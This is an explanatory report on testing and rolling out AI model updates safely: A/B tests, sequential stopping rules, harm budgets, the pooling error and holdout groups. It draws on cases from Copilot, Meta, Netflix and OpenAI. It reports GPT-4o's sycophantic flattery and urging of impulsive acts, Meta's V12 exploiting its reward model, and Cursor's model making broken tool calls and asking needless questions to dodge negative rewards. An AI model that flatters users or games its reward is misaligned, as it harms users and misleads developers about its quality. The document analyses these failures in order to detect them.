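A developer usually has many candidates for the new version and can try only a few on users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft chose which candidates to try for the model behind Copilot's code suggestions. The team saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and ran each copy on 19 test cases. It ran the best copies on four larger benchmarks, used those that remained in its own work, and then tried the few still left on live users. Over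 two phases of development, 24 candidates reached live users.

The developer then assigns users at random, normally with the hashing formula described earlier. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of the traffic to Meta's AI characters, as a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power. Before looking at any outcome, the developer should check that the groups are the right size. If a 50–50 split of a million users leaves only 495,000 in the treatment group, the shortfall is ten standard deviations, far too large for chance. Something has removed users from one group, so the two groups are no longer comparable. The new version might, for example, crash before it records some users.

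Both groups have to be measured over the same days, partly because people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For English prompts, the share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17% and rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. If a developer compared this month's ratings of a new model with last month's ratings of the old one, that drift would make the new model look worse by comparison than it is.

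The Copilot tests ran for 5 to 14 days, most of them for at least seven, so that weekday and weekend habits would average out. In the first phase, the new model was supposed to respond faster and with less output while keeping the quality of its suggestions, so the main measures were speed and output length. Because a model can also get faster by suggesting less useful code, Microsoft also tracked guardrail metrics, including how many suggestions users accepted, dismissed or ignored, how much accepted code they kept, and whether they accepted suggestions on more than one day.

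The team would accept a candidate only if it made the intended improvement and no guardrail metric got significantly worse. Even then, the team could hold the candidate back if the margins of error were too wide to rule out a decline, or if its own testers found the suggestions unacceptable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after A/B tests gave encouraging results. It withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

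Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations that scored the model on math, coding, chat quality and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experts also held long conversations with the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

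The offline results generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the A/B test compared a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of the winner, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

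The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model's behavior fell short of expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

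### Low power or the wrong measure

The A/B test's size probably doesn't explain why it failed to detect the problem. A small test can miss a rare harm, but users noticed the flattery almost at once, so it probably wasn't rare. If 5% of conversations were sycophantic on the old version and 10% on the new one, a test would need only about 430 conversations per group, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A larger test would also have made the users' preference for HH more certain, which would have strengthened the case for launching it.

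OpenAI's account supports the explanation that the test measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. The test did include thumbs ratings, but these can favor agreeable replies.

OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the update, and it thinks this signal probably amplified the shift toward agreeableness. The company then used the same kind of rating to help evaluate the update, so the ratings weren't an independent check. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to earn more of them in a test, whether its replies have become more useful or only more flattering.

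Nie and colleagues found a similar bias at Meta. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. The team therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank training examples, not as a direct reward for the model.

The public complaints don't show that OpenAI's A/B test misjudged what users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's "most vocal users" hated the update, but vocal users are a self-selected sample, and the average user may have still preferred the updated version, HH. If so, the test was right about preferences, and the reason to withdraw the update was that it broke OpenAI's own standards for model behavior, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

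An A/B test also measures only the difference from the control version, which may have the same fault. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG. If GG was the control, as seems likely, even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG.

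Small increases can accumulate over many releases if a developer compares each candidate only with the version before it. Five updates that each raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 10% would raise it by 61% in total, though each increase might look too small to matter in its own test. The developer can guard against this by comparing every candidate with the same older version or by setting a fixed limit on the rate.

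### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B experiments and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it trains on and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first.

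There is some evidence that later models improved. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by August 2025, OpenAI was saying GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health issues, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This comparison can't show that the new launch rules worked, because OpenAI was also training its models specifically to handle distress.

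OpenAI's response to complaints that GPT-5 was too formal was a better sign that its review process had changed. The company made the model "warmer and friendlier" and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, in a statement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its forum. The statement gave no figures, but OpenAI was by then checking a personality update for sycophancy, which it had missed in April.

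User preferences still shape the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5's autoswitcher learns from how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The GitHub Copilot experiments

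Microsoft faced a similar conflict between numbers and testers, but sided with the testers. In the second round of live tests of the new Copilot model, two candidates met all the quantitative criteria. Further testing found that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. Microsoft kept training, and later turned failures like these into the 19 test cases it used to screen candidates.

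The model that Microsoft chose at the end of the first phase showed suggestions 6.8% faster than the old system and produced 59% less output. No guardrail metric got significantly worse, but the test may have had too little statistical power to detect some harms. Dismissed suggestions rose by 16%, with a margin of error of 19 points either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise.

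At the start of the second phase, Microsoft tested whether the new model could also replace the separate model that Copilot still used to complete the line a programmer was typing. The guardrails showed a serious regression. Users accepted 22% fewer suggestions, and the amount of accepted code they kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 19%. The team then trained the model further on code completion and changed how the editor presented suggestions. In separate tests, it compared the final model alone and the final model with the editor changes against the system from the first phase.

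| Measure, per user | New model alone | New model with editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% (±7.5) | +4.4% (±7.4) |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% (±12.2) | −10.1% (±9.9) |
| Accepted code kept for 30 seconds | −13.3% (±7.5) | −3.3% (±5.7) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% (±1.6) | −11.0% (±1.1) |

The same model looks worse than the old system in one test and acceptable in the other. Because the two columns come from separate experiments, the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the effect of the editor changes. A third comparison is cleaner because both groups had the same model and differed only in whether a suggestion the user had ignored could reappear in another form. Preventing these repeats cut dismissals by 22%.

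Microsoft's 10% fall in dismissals is weaker evidence than it looks. It is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the experiment's 12 metrics. It also comes from the test Microsoft used to select the version, which tends to exaggerate the effect. If ten candidates all had no effect on dismissals, and each test had the same margin of error as this one, the candidate with the best result would show a fall of about 8% on average. The actual exaggeration is probably smaller, because Microsoft judged candidates on many measures. Testing the chosen version again on new users would remove this exaggeration.

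The team also declined to combine the two phases into one figure for the total improvement. The first phase compared the new model with the original system, and the second compared a later model with the system that resulted from the first, on different users and at a different time. Multiplying the two changes would assume that the effect measured in one group and period also held in the other. To measure the total, Microsoft would have had to run the original system alongside the final one.

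Offline benchmarks couldn't replace the live tests. Across 20 candidates with completed experiments, none of the associations the paper shows between a benchmark score and a live outcome remained significant after correction. Each phase had about ten experiments, so only a very strong association would have been detectable. The result is therefore weak evidence against the benchmarks, but it also gives no reason to trust them to predict what users will do.

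### Engagement, satisfaction and welfare

Meta was unusually open that the goal in testing its AI characters was engagement. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch beat the version before them. One of the strongest, V14, raised "engagement breadth" by 8.8% and "engagement depth" by 11.2%. Breadth is the share of the test's days or other periods on which a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

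Depth can rise even when no user engages more. Suppose each group has 500 heavy users, who send 40 messages each on the old version, and 500 light users, who send 10 each, for an average of 25. If the new version drives away 300 of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain is 31, a rise of 26%, although total messages fall by 12%. The comparison is no longer fair because the new version affects who stays. Breadth would fall in this hypothetical example, but it rose for V14, so this problem probably doesn't explain Meta's gains.

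Meta trained V12, the model that failed, with a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the A/B test with live users, however, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that V12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and set a 65% ceiling on that rate for later versions. The A/B test caught the failure because it measured the outcomes Meta wanted rather than the approximation used in training.

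If the developer wants users to be better off, however, engagement only approximates that goal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a test on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, with 10% of traffic in each group. The new model significantly increased a measure of how much users read its answers, which the paper takes as a sign that they found the answers helpful. The paper also suggests that users had less need to rephrase their searches. But a longer answer takes longer to read, and a user who gives up also stops rephrasing. The random assignment supports the claim that the model changed these behaviors, but it doesn't show why users behaved that way.

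Even a simple success rate can mislead. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reported that a new model for its Tab feature made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions. The benefit to programmers was mostly fewer interruptions.

Cursor also trains its Composer model on how users respond to it, and says this lets it ship an improved version as often as every five hours. At that rate, more than 30 newer versions could appear during a seven-day test, making the test out of date long before it finished. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. As with the thumbs ratings at OpenAI, a metric that also served as the reward would be a poor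 way to detect these behaviors.

Higher usage may even be a sign of worse outcomes for users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harms them. Still, a developer can't assume that a version people use more is better for them.

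Developers can instead score replies against a standard that users don't set. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on replies that fell short of its guidelines are an example. More than 170 mental health experts helped with that update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Such a measure can improve while users' ratings fall, so developers need one if they suspect that people like something that is bad for them.

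### Grading both groups' conversations

A randomized test identifies effects only on outcomes that somebody measures, but a developer that keeps conversation logs can measure more outcomes after the test has ended. It can sample conversations from each group, hide which version produced them, and have people or a grader model score them for sycophancy or any other behavior. Random assignment makes this comparison as fair as a comparison of thumbs-up ratings.

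Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, ran a randomized comparison with human graders at the company T-Tech. Their system works through a customer-support procedure on the operator's screen, opening and filling in forms and sending messages. It hands over to a human when a second model's confidence in the next step is too low. The researchers randomized by customer and checked that the two groups had similar traffic and operator time before the test. The same pool of operators served both groups.

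The main measure was the time an operator actively spent per customer. In the first test, with 15,500 customers per group for seven days, operator time fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%, compared with support by humans alone. In the second, with 77,000 per group for 32 days, it fell from 125 to 105 seconds, or 16%, compared with an older scripted chatbot. The third test, with 17,000 per group for seven days, removed the requirement that a human confirm the last step. The paper reports a 25% fall, but its averages of 188 and 150 seconds give 20%.

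Operator time would also fall if the system closed chats without solving the customer's problem. So trained evaluators scored a sample of chats from 0 to 100, using the company's standard rubric for human operators. They did not know how each chat had been handled. Three evaluators scored each chat, and their scores agreed well. None of the three tests found a significant difference in quality.

This is good evidence that typical quality did not fall much, since 400 chats are enough to estimate an average score to within about 3 points. It is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes, because the average would drop by only a tenth of a point if one chat in 1,000 went from a perfect score to zero.

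OpenAI could have run the same kind of check on the GPT-4o update. Its testers had a vague impression that something was off, and the A/B test had produced conversations with both versions. OpenAI could have turned that impression into a specific question, such as whether a reply praises a bad idea, and had a grader answer it for both groups. This would have taken far less time than the rollback and its aftermath, and it would have given the testers a number to compare with the ratings.

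The main weakness of grading is that someone has to know what to look for. Microsoft's main grader for Copilot covered 14 quality criteria but didn't reliably flag code inserted in the wrong place, so the team built a second grader for that fault alone. A grader model may also favor flattering responses, as users do, especially if its developer trained it on user ratings.

Grading only some conversations can also bias the comparison. Suppose a developer grades only emotional conversations, and the new version's warmth leads more users to start them. The graded conversations for the two versions then involve different kinds of people and problems. It is safer to count sycophantic conversations per assigned user, including users who had none.

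Logs also end with the conversation, so a grader can tell that the model encouraged someone to quit a job or stop taking medication, but usually not whether the person did so. To find out, the developer would have to ask users later, with their consent, and compare the two groups' answers.

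## Gradual rollouts and the decision to continue or stop

In the A/B tests described so far, each version kept a fixed share of users until the test ended. In a staged rollout, the new version's share grows, and at every step the developer decides whether to widen the release, wait, or roll it back.

### The steps of a rollout

A gradual rollout starts with a canary, often 1% of users or fewer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary tests at a streaming company, which halts the release and restores the old version if, for instance, errors rise.

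The developer then holds the share steady for a period called the soak time, because some faults take hours or days to appear. A server may slowly run out of memory, and a chatbot may go wrong only when a user resumes a conversation days later.

The developer then widens the rollout in steps, such as 5%, 10% and 25%, each with its own soak time. A wider step reaches more people, so it can reveal rarer harms. Full release ends the comparison because everyone gets the new version, unless the developer keeps a holdout group on the old one.

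A gradual release limits damage only if someone watches it and can stop it in time. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) notes that Apple's App Store can release an app update over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google Play gives developers more control over the pace. A rollout can also finish before the developer detects a problem. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all users in two days, and OpenAI took two more days to conclude that something was wrong.

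### Limiting damage and measuring the effect

LinkedIn runs more than 5,000 experiments a year and found that its engineers were widening releases inefficiently. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* (for speed, quality and risk) that in 2015 the engineers used over 300 different sequences of steps, averaging four steps each. They spent about as long at 5% of users (6 days) as at 50% (6.5 days), as if every step had the same purpose. Xu and colleagues instead divide a rollout into four phases.

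| Phase | Share on the new version | Purpose | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 1% to 25% | Limit damage | As short as the risk allows |
| Measurement step | 50% | Measure the effect | At least a week |
| Load steps (optional) | For example, 75% | Check that servers can cope | A day or less, including peak hours |
| Holdout (optional) | For example, 95% | Learn whether the effect lasts | Usually over a month |

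The measurement step gives the new version to half the users because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. The margin of error is five times as wide with a 1% canary as with an even split. The step lasts at least a week, partly because heavy users are overrepresented in a one-day test.

Xu and colleagues advise engineers not to hold a rollout at a small share of users while waiting for a significant result. In their example, a new feature cuts revenue by 1%, too little to detect with 10% of users even after two weeks. Two days at 50% would have revealed the drop and lost the company less money.

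That advice applies poorly to rare harms. It relies on a second week adding little information, which holds for LinkedIn's metrics because most of the users have already appeared and their habits are stable. The number of rare incidents, however, keeps growing in proportion to time. For a harm that strikes a few users in a million, two weeks at 10% would give a margin of error about 37% narrower than two days at 50%, but would also mean 40% more user-days of exposure to the new version.

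LinkedIn automated the decision to widen. Every day, the software estimates the risk of moving to a larger share as

$$R(q) = |\delta| \times r \times q$$

where $\delta$ is the relative change in a metric, $r$ is the fraction of traffic that the feature affects and $q$ is the proposed share of users. Both fractions have a minimum value, so that a terrible experience for a few people still counts as risky. The software recommends the largest share whose risk is below a tolerance that the metric's owner has set.

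Two of LinkedIn's settings would be dangerous for a model that might do serious harm. The company accepts up to a 20% chance of approving a step that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a tolerable one, because it can find bad experiments quickly by other means. If seven days pass without a clear answer, the software recommends going ahead, so a harm too rare to show up in a week will nearly always get through. A developer worried about severe harms would want to reverse both settings.

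Xu and colleagues replayed the method on 484 past experiments. It stopped 29% of them before they reached 50% of users. The rest would have reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. At the 5% step, it approved 58% of the experiments after one day and would have approved all of them again after a full week. This is evidence that the recommendations are stable, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the replay had no independent record of which features did harm.

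### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

During a rollout, engineers may check a dashboard every hour to catch faults early. However, an ordinary significance test is reliable only if they run it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra check raises the probability of finding a "significant" difference by chance. If an experimenter compares two identical versions at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

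Checking results more often makes false alarms more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments in which nothing had an effect, and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the experiments produced at least one false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, ran 100 simulations with two identical versions and tested after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations.

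Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) explain in *Always Valid Inference* that an experimenter who keeps checking the results indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them, in standard errors, keeps fluctuating at random as data comes in, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix saw their own engineers check repeatedly. The false alarms can send developers looking for faults that don't exist and erode their trust in the canary test. But waiting for the planned end of the test leaves users exposed to a fault that the data may already show.

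### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over all looks below the chosen level. Johari and colleagues define an always-valid p-value as one that keeps its guarantee no matter when the experimenter stops. If the versions don't differ, the probability that the p-value is at or below 5% at the moment of stopping is at most 5%, even if the experimenter stopped because the result looked good. Similarly, a 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the experiment, that all contain the true effect with a probability of at least 95%.

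For counts of incidents there is a simple formula. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, treat each new incident as a draw that could have come from either version. If the versions are equally harmful and a share $s$ of users has the new one, each incident comes from the new version with probability $s$. After $a$ incidents on the new version and $b$ on the old, their test statistic for two versions is

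$$O = \frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!\; s^{a}(1-s)^{b}}$$

$O$ measures how much better the incidents so far fit the explanation that the versions differ in harmfulness by some unknown amount than the explanation that they are equally harmful. The developer stops when $O$ reaches 20, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 in 20. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest $O$ so far.

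The guarantee holds because $O$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and uses the record so far to bet on which version each incident will come from. If the versions are equally harmful, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average winnings are zero whatever the strategy. If the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the average final sum more than 1 dollar, which is impossible in a fair game.

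With half of users on each version, eight incidents in a row on the new version give $O = 28$ and stop the release. Seven give only 16, which is not enough to stop, whereas an ordinary two-sided test run once would reach significance with six. If the new version multiplies the harm by ten, a typical run of 12 incidents would have 11 from the new version, giving $O = 26$. If it doubles the harm, the test typically stops at around 90 incidents, 60 of them on the new version. The fixed-size design described earlier needed about 71 for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A sequential test therefore stops quickly for large harms but is slower than a well-planned single test for small ones.

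The formula assumes that incidents are independent, so the developer should count each person once. The rate of harm can vary over time, for example by rising at night or at the weekend, provided it changes by the same factor on both versions.

Confidence sequences have a similar drawback. The kind that *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* uses is at least about 55% wider than an ordinary interval from the same data. Companies evidently find this worthwhile. Johari and colleagues' method went into a commercial testing platform in January 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service at Adobe based on confidence sequences.

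Netflix uses sequential tests to decide whether a new version of its app can go to everyone. Lindon and colleagues describe a canary in which a bug stopped some devices from playing videos. The p-value fell below 1% after about 11 seconds. In another canary, where videos took longer to start, this took about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. Lindon and Malek report a third case, in which the test took less than a second to detect a bug that would have affected about 60% of devices.

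These tests were fast because the faults were common and Netflix records a huge number of video starts. Sequential testing lets a team check results early without inflating the false positive rate, but the team still has to wait for enough data. A chatbot harm that affects one user in a million would produce a dozen incidents only after millions of people had used the new version. Someone would also have to recognize each incident, which is harder than recording that a video failed to start.

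If the versions are the same, a sequential test may run forever without an alarm, so the developer also needs a rule for passing a release. Lindon and colleagues set a tolerance in advance and end the canary once the confidence sequence shows that any difference is smaller than the tolerance. For a rare harm, the equivalent rule is to continue the rollout only when the upper end of the interval for the increase in harm is below the largest increase the developer has decided it could accept.

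### A budget for harm

A developer can also decide how much harm it will accept from the whole rollout and use the results to decide how fast to expand it. Li and colleagues at LinkedIn and Harvard designed an algorithm for this that measures harm as any loss to the business. This section applies the same method to extra incidents, meaning those that would not have happened on the old version.

The developer chooses two inputs before the release: a budget $B$, such as 50 extra incidents, and a tolerance $\delta$, the largest acceptable probability of exceeding the budget. It then divides the tolerance among the $T$ steps of the rollout. If $\Delta_t$ is the risk allowed at step $t$, the steps must satisfy

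$$(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)\cdots(1-\Delta_T) \ge 1-\delta$$

With a 5% tolerance and ten equal steps, each step gets a risk of about 0.5%.

Nobody can count extra incidents directly, because some users would have come to harm on the old version too. So the algorithm estimates them. It starts with a prior, a rough guess about the average outcome on each version and how uncertain that guess is. After every step, it updates the guess with the new results, giving more weight to the data as they accumulate. It then predicts the total number of extra incidents $R_t(m)$ by the end of the next step if $m$ users get the new version, and picks the largest $m$ for which

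$$\Pr\big(R_t(m) \ge B \mid \text{results so far}\big) \le \Delta_t$$

The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half the users in a step, since a larger share would make the comparison less precise. If no value of $m$ satisfies the condition, it gives the new version to nobody. The probabilities come from normal distributions, so the algorithm can find $m$ just by solving a quadratic equation.

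In a hypothetical example, the old version harms 10 users per million, and a canary of 750,000 people on the new version has 9 cases where 7.5 would be expected. The best estimate is 2 extra cases per million, with a standard error of 4. If the developer has 50 extra cases left in its budget and accepts a 0.5% risk of exceeding it in the next step, it can release to about 3.5 million more people. The new version would harm an estimated 7 of them, but the true rate might be several times higher. With the same estimate from a canary of 12 million, the standard error would be 1, and the same budget would allow about 6.8 million. The algorithm keeps a step small when the developer knows little, whereas LinkedIn's earlier method proceeded after seven days even if the results were inconclusive.

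Li and colleagues prove that the probability of exceeding the budget is at most $\delta$ if outcomes follow their normal model. They also simulated 5,000 rollouts in each of several other situations, with ten steps of 500 users and a tolerance of 5%. The rollouts exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, whether outcomes were normal, binary or prone to extreme values. The method also worked when a user's outcomes on the two versions were correlated.

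The method failed when the new version's effect got worse at every step, because the algorithm predicts each step from the previous ones and so kept underestimating the harm. The guarantee also requires that the version one user gets does not affect other users' outcomes, and that outcomes are known before the next step. The normal approximation is rough for rare harms with only a few cases. Because the method measures net harm, cases that the new version prevents offset cases that it causes.

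### The pooling error

As the new version's share of users grows, combining results from different days can make a better version look worse. Suppose the developer gives the new version to 1% of users on a weekday and then to 50% at the weekend. A million people use the chatbot in each period, and harm is twice as common at the weekend.

| Period | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 99 cases among 990,000 users (10 per 100,000) | 0.9 expected cases among 10,000 users (9 per 100,000) |
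| Weekend | 100 cases among 500,000 users (20 per 100,000) | 90 cases among 500,000 users (18 per 100,000) |
| Pooled | 199 cases among 1,490,000 users (13.4 per 100,000) | 90.9 cases among 510,000 users (17.8 per 100,000) |

The new version is 10% safer in both periods, but its pooled rate is a third higher. About 98% of the new version's users come from the weekend, compared with 34% of the old version's, so the pooled figures mostly compare a weekend with a weekday. The period is a confounder, and statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The false difference is 2.1 standard errors, so it would be significant in an ordinary test, and the developer might roll back the safer version.

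The fix is to compare the versions within each period and then combine the differences, weighting each by the period's share of all users:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_t w_t \left(p_t^{\text{new}} - p_t^{\text{old}}\right)$$

The weekday difference is −1 per 100,000 and the weekend difference is −2. Each period has half the users, so the combined effect is −1.5 per 100,000, or 13.5 on the new version compared with 15 on the old one. In the stop-any-time test for incidents, the developer also has to score each incident against the share $s$ that applied when it happened.

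This removes the bias but leaves a noisy estimate, because a weekday canary of 10,000 people is expected to have less than one case. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 5 per 100,000, compared with 2.8 for the weekend alone. A simpler option is to use only the 50% step, if it lasts long enough to be representative. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) recommends at least a full week if the day of the week is the problem. It also warns that people who first appear during that step are less likely to be frequent users, because many frequent users already have a version.

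Experimenters have long known about this error. Slides from Microsoft (2009) give an example with the same numbers of users, in which a treatment had the better conversion rate on Friday (2.30% against 2.02%) and on Saturday (1.20% against 1.00%) but the worse one overall (1.22% against 1.68%). Software that automatically moves users toward the version that seems to be winning can also cause the error. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a digital marketing case in which such an algorithm shifted traffic between messages, and the running averages pointed in a different direction from the daily comparisons.

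A difference between versions that changes from step to step can be informative if the developer compares the versions properly within each step. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn test whose measured effect shrank as more users got the treatment. One possible reason is interference. If early users gain an advantage over others who are competing for the same thing, that advantage shrinks as everyone gets the treatment. But the steps happened at different times, so before blaming interference, the developer has to rule out that the effect changed over time.

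### Waves that chance did not choose

The analysis so far assumes that the users who get the new version first are chosen at random. Many developers instead choose them by region, subscription plan or waiting list. Countries differ in language and in what people ask a chatbot, paying subscribers use it more than free users, and people who join a waiting list are more enthusiastic than those who don't. Any of these differences could produce a gap in harm rates between the groups, even if the new version is no more or less harmful than the old one.

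freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, describes how companies often release AI features to business customers. The first wave tends to consist of customers with the most engaged administrators, the largest accounts or the best relationships with the company, and those customers would have done better anyway. Its tutorial uses simulated data on 50,000 users, in which an AI feature raises the rate of completed tasks by 5 percentage points. After launch, the first wave's rate was 64.3%, against 55.5% for customers still waiting, which suggests an effect of nearly 9 points.

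Difference-in-differences does better by comparing changes. The first wave's rate had risen by 5.2 points since before the launch, while the waiting customers' rate had fallen by 0.1, so the estimated effect is 5.3 points. This is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the feature. That was true by design in the simulation, but it may not be true of real customers. If the developer picked the first wave because those customers were growing fast, they would probably have kept growing faster than the others even without the feature. Comparing the groups' trends before the launch can expose a problem, but similar past trends don't prove that the trends would have stayed similar.

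Random timing removes the need for this assumption. In a stepped-wedge design, every group eventually gets the new version, in random order. A developer with 24 business customers could draw lots to form six sets of four and switch one set every two weeks. In each period, it compares customers who have switched with those still waiting. This suits a developer that has to release in waves, perhaps because computing capacity is limited, and can't leave any customer on the old version permanently. A waiting list can work the same way if the developer draws names from it at random.

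The design has weaknesses. The share of customers with the new version grows during the rollout, so the developer must compare customers on the old and new versions within the same period to avoid the pooling error. A rollout with few groups also gives weak evidence. Four regions that switch one at a time can do so in only 24 orders, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 24. After the last group switches, no customers remain on the old version for comparison.

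One of the first stepped-wedge trials began in The Gambia in 1986. Vaccination teams introduced the hepatitis B vaccine one after another, in random order, over about four years, so that researchers could later compare rates of liver cancer, which takes decades to develop. This comparison was possible because most children born before their local team started never got the vaccine. A chatbot company that switches every user to the new model has no such unexposed group to compare against later.

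### Harms slower than the rollout

A soak time can't reveal harms that appear only after it ends. Someone's dependence on a chatbot may build up over weeks, and bad financial advice may do its damage months later. Suppose a new version causes a harm whose delay after first use is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. A seven-day soak would reveal about 21% of the cases among people who started on the first day.

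Widening the release makes this worse, because most of the people on the new version have only just received it. If the developer moves from 1% to 5% to 25% of users, with a week at each step, then only about a quarter of the harm already caused will have appeared when the developer decides on full release after three weeks. A harm budget would seem largely unused, much as in the simulation where Li and colleagues' algorithm failed because the effect kept getting worse.

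The developer can get an earlier warning by grouping people by the date they first got the new version. The canary users have had it longest, so about half of their cases would have appeared within three weeks. But they are only 1% of users, too few to show a rare harm reliably. The soak would have to last about 90 days for 95% of their cases to appear, and many developers would have replaced the model by then.

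## Holdout groups and longer randomized trials

A holdout group is a random set of users kept on the old version so that the comparison can continue for months after the rollout ends. If people slowly come to depend on the new chatbot, the holdout group shows how many would have become dependent anyway.

Some holdouts exclude users from a single change, and others from everything a company launches over a long period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a holdout of the second kind at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps one group of users out of all of them to measure their combined effect. A chatbot developer could use such a group to catch the slow drift described earlier, in which several updates each make the model slightly more sycophantic. The test of each update may not detect its small effect, but the difference between the holdout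 group and other users grows with each update.

A long holdout also collects more cases of a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users keeps 0.5% of them, or 6 million people, on the old version, which seriously harms one in a million users each week, different people each time. After one week, the holdout group would have about 6 cases, enough to detect only a very large difference between the versions. After 26 weeks, it would have about 156, enough to detect a difference of about 22%.

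### Why a short test can mislead

Users' first reaction to a change often fades. Pinterest found that badges, the small counters on an app's icon, raised its number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change in what people see takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test will show only about 15% of it.

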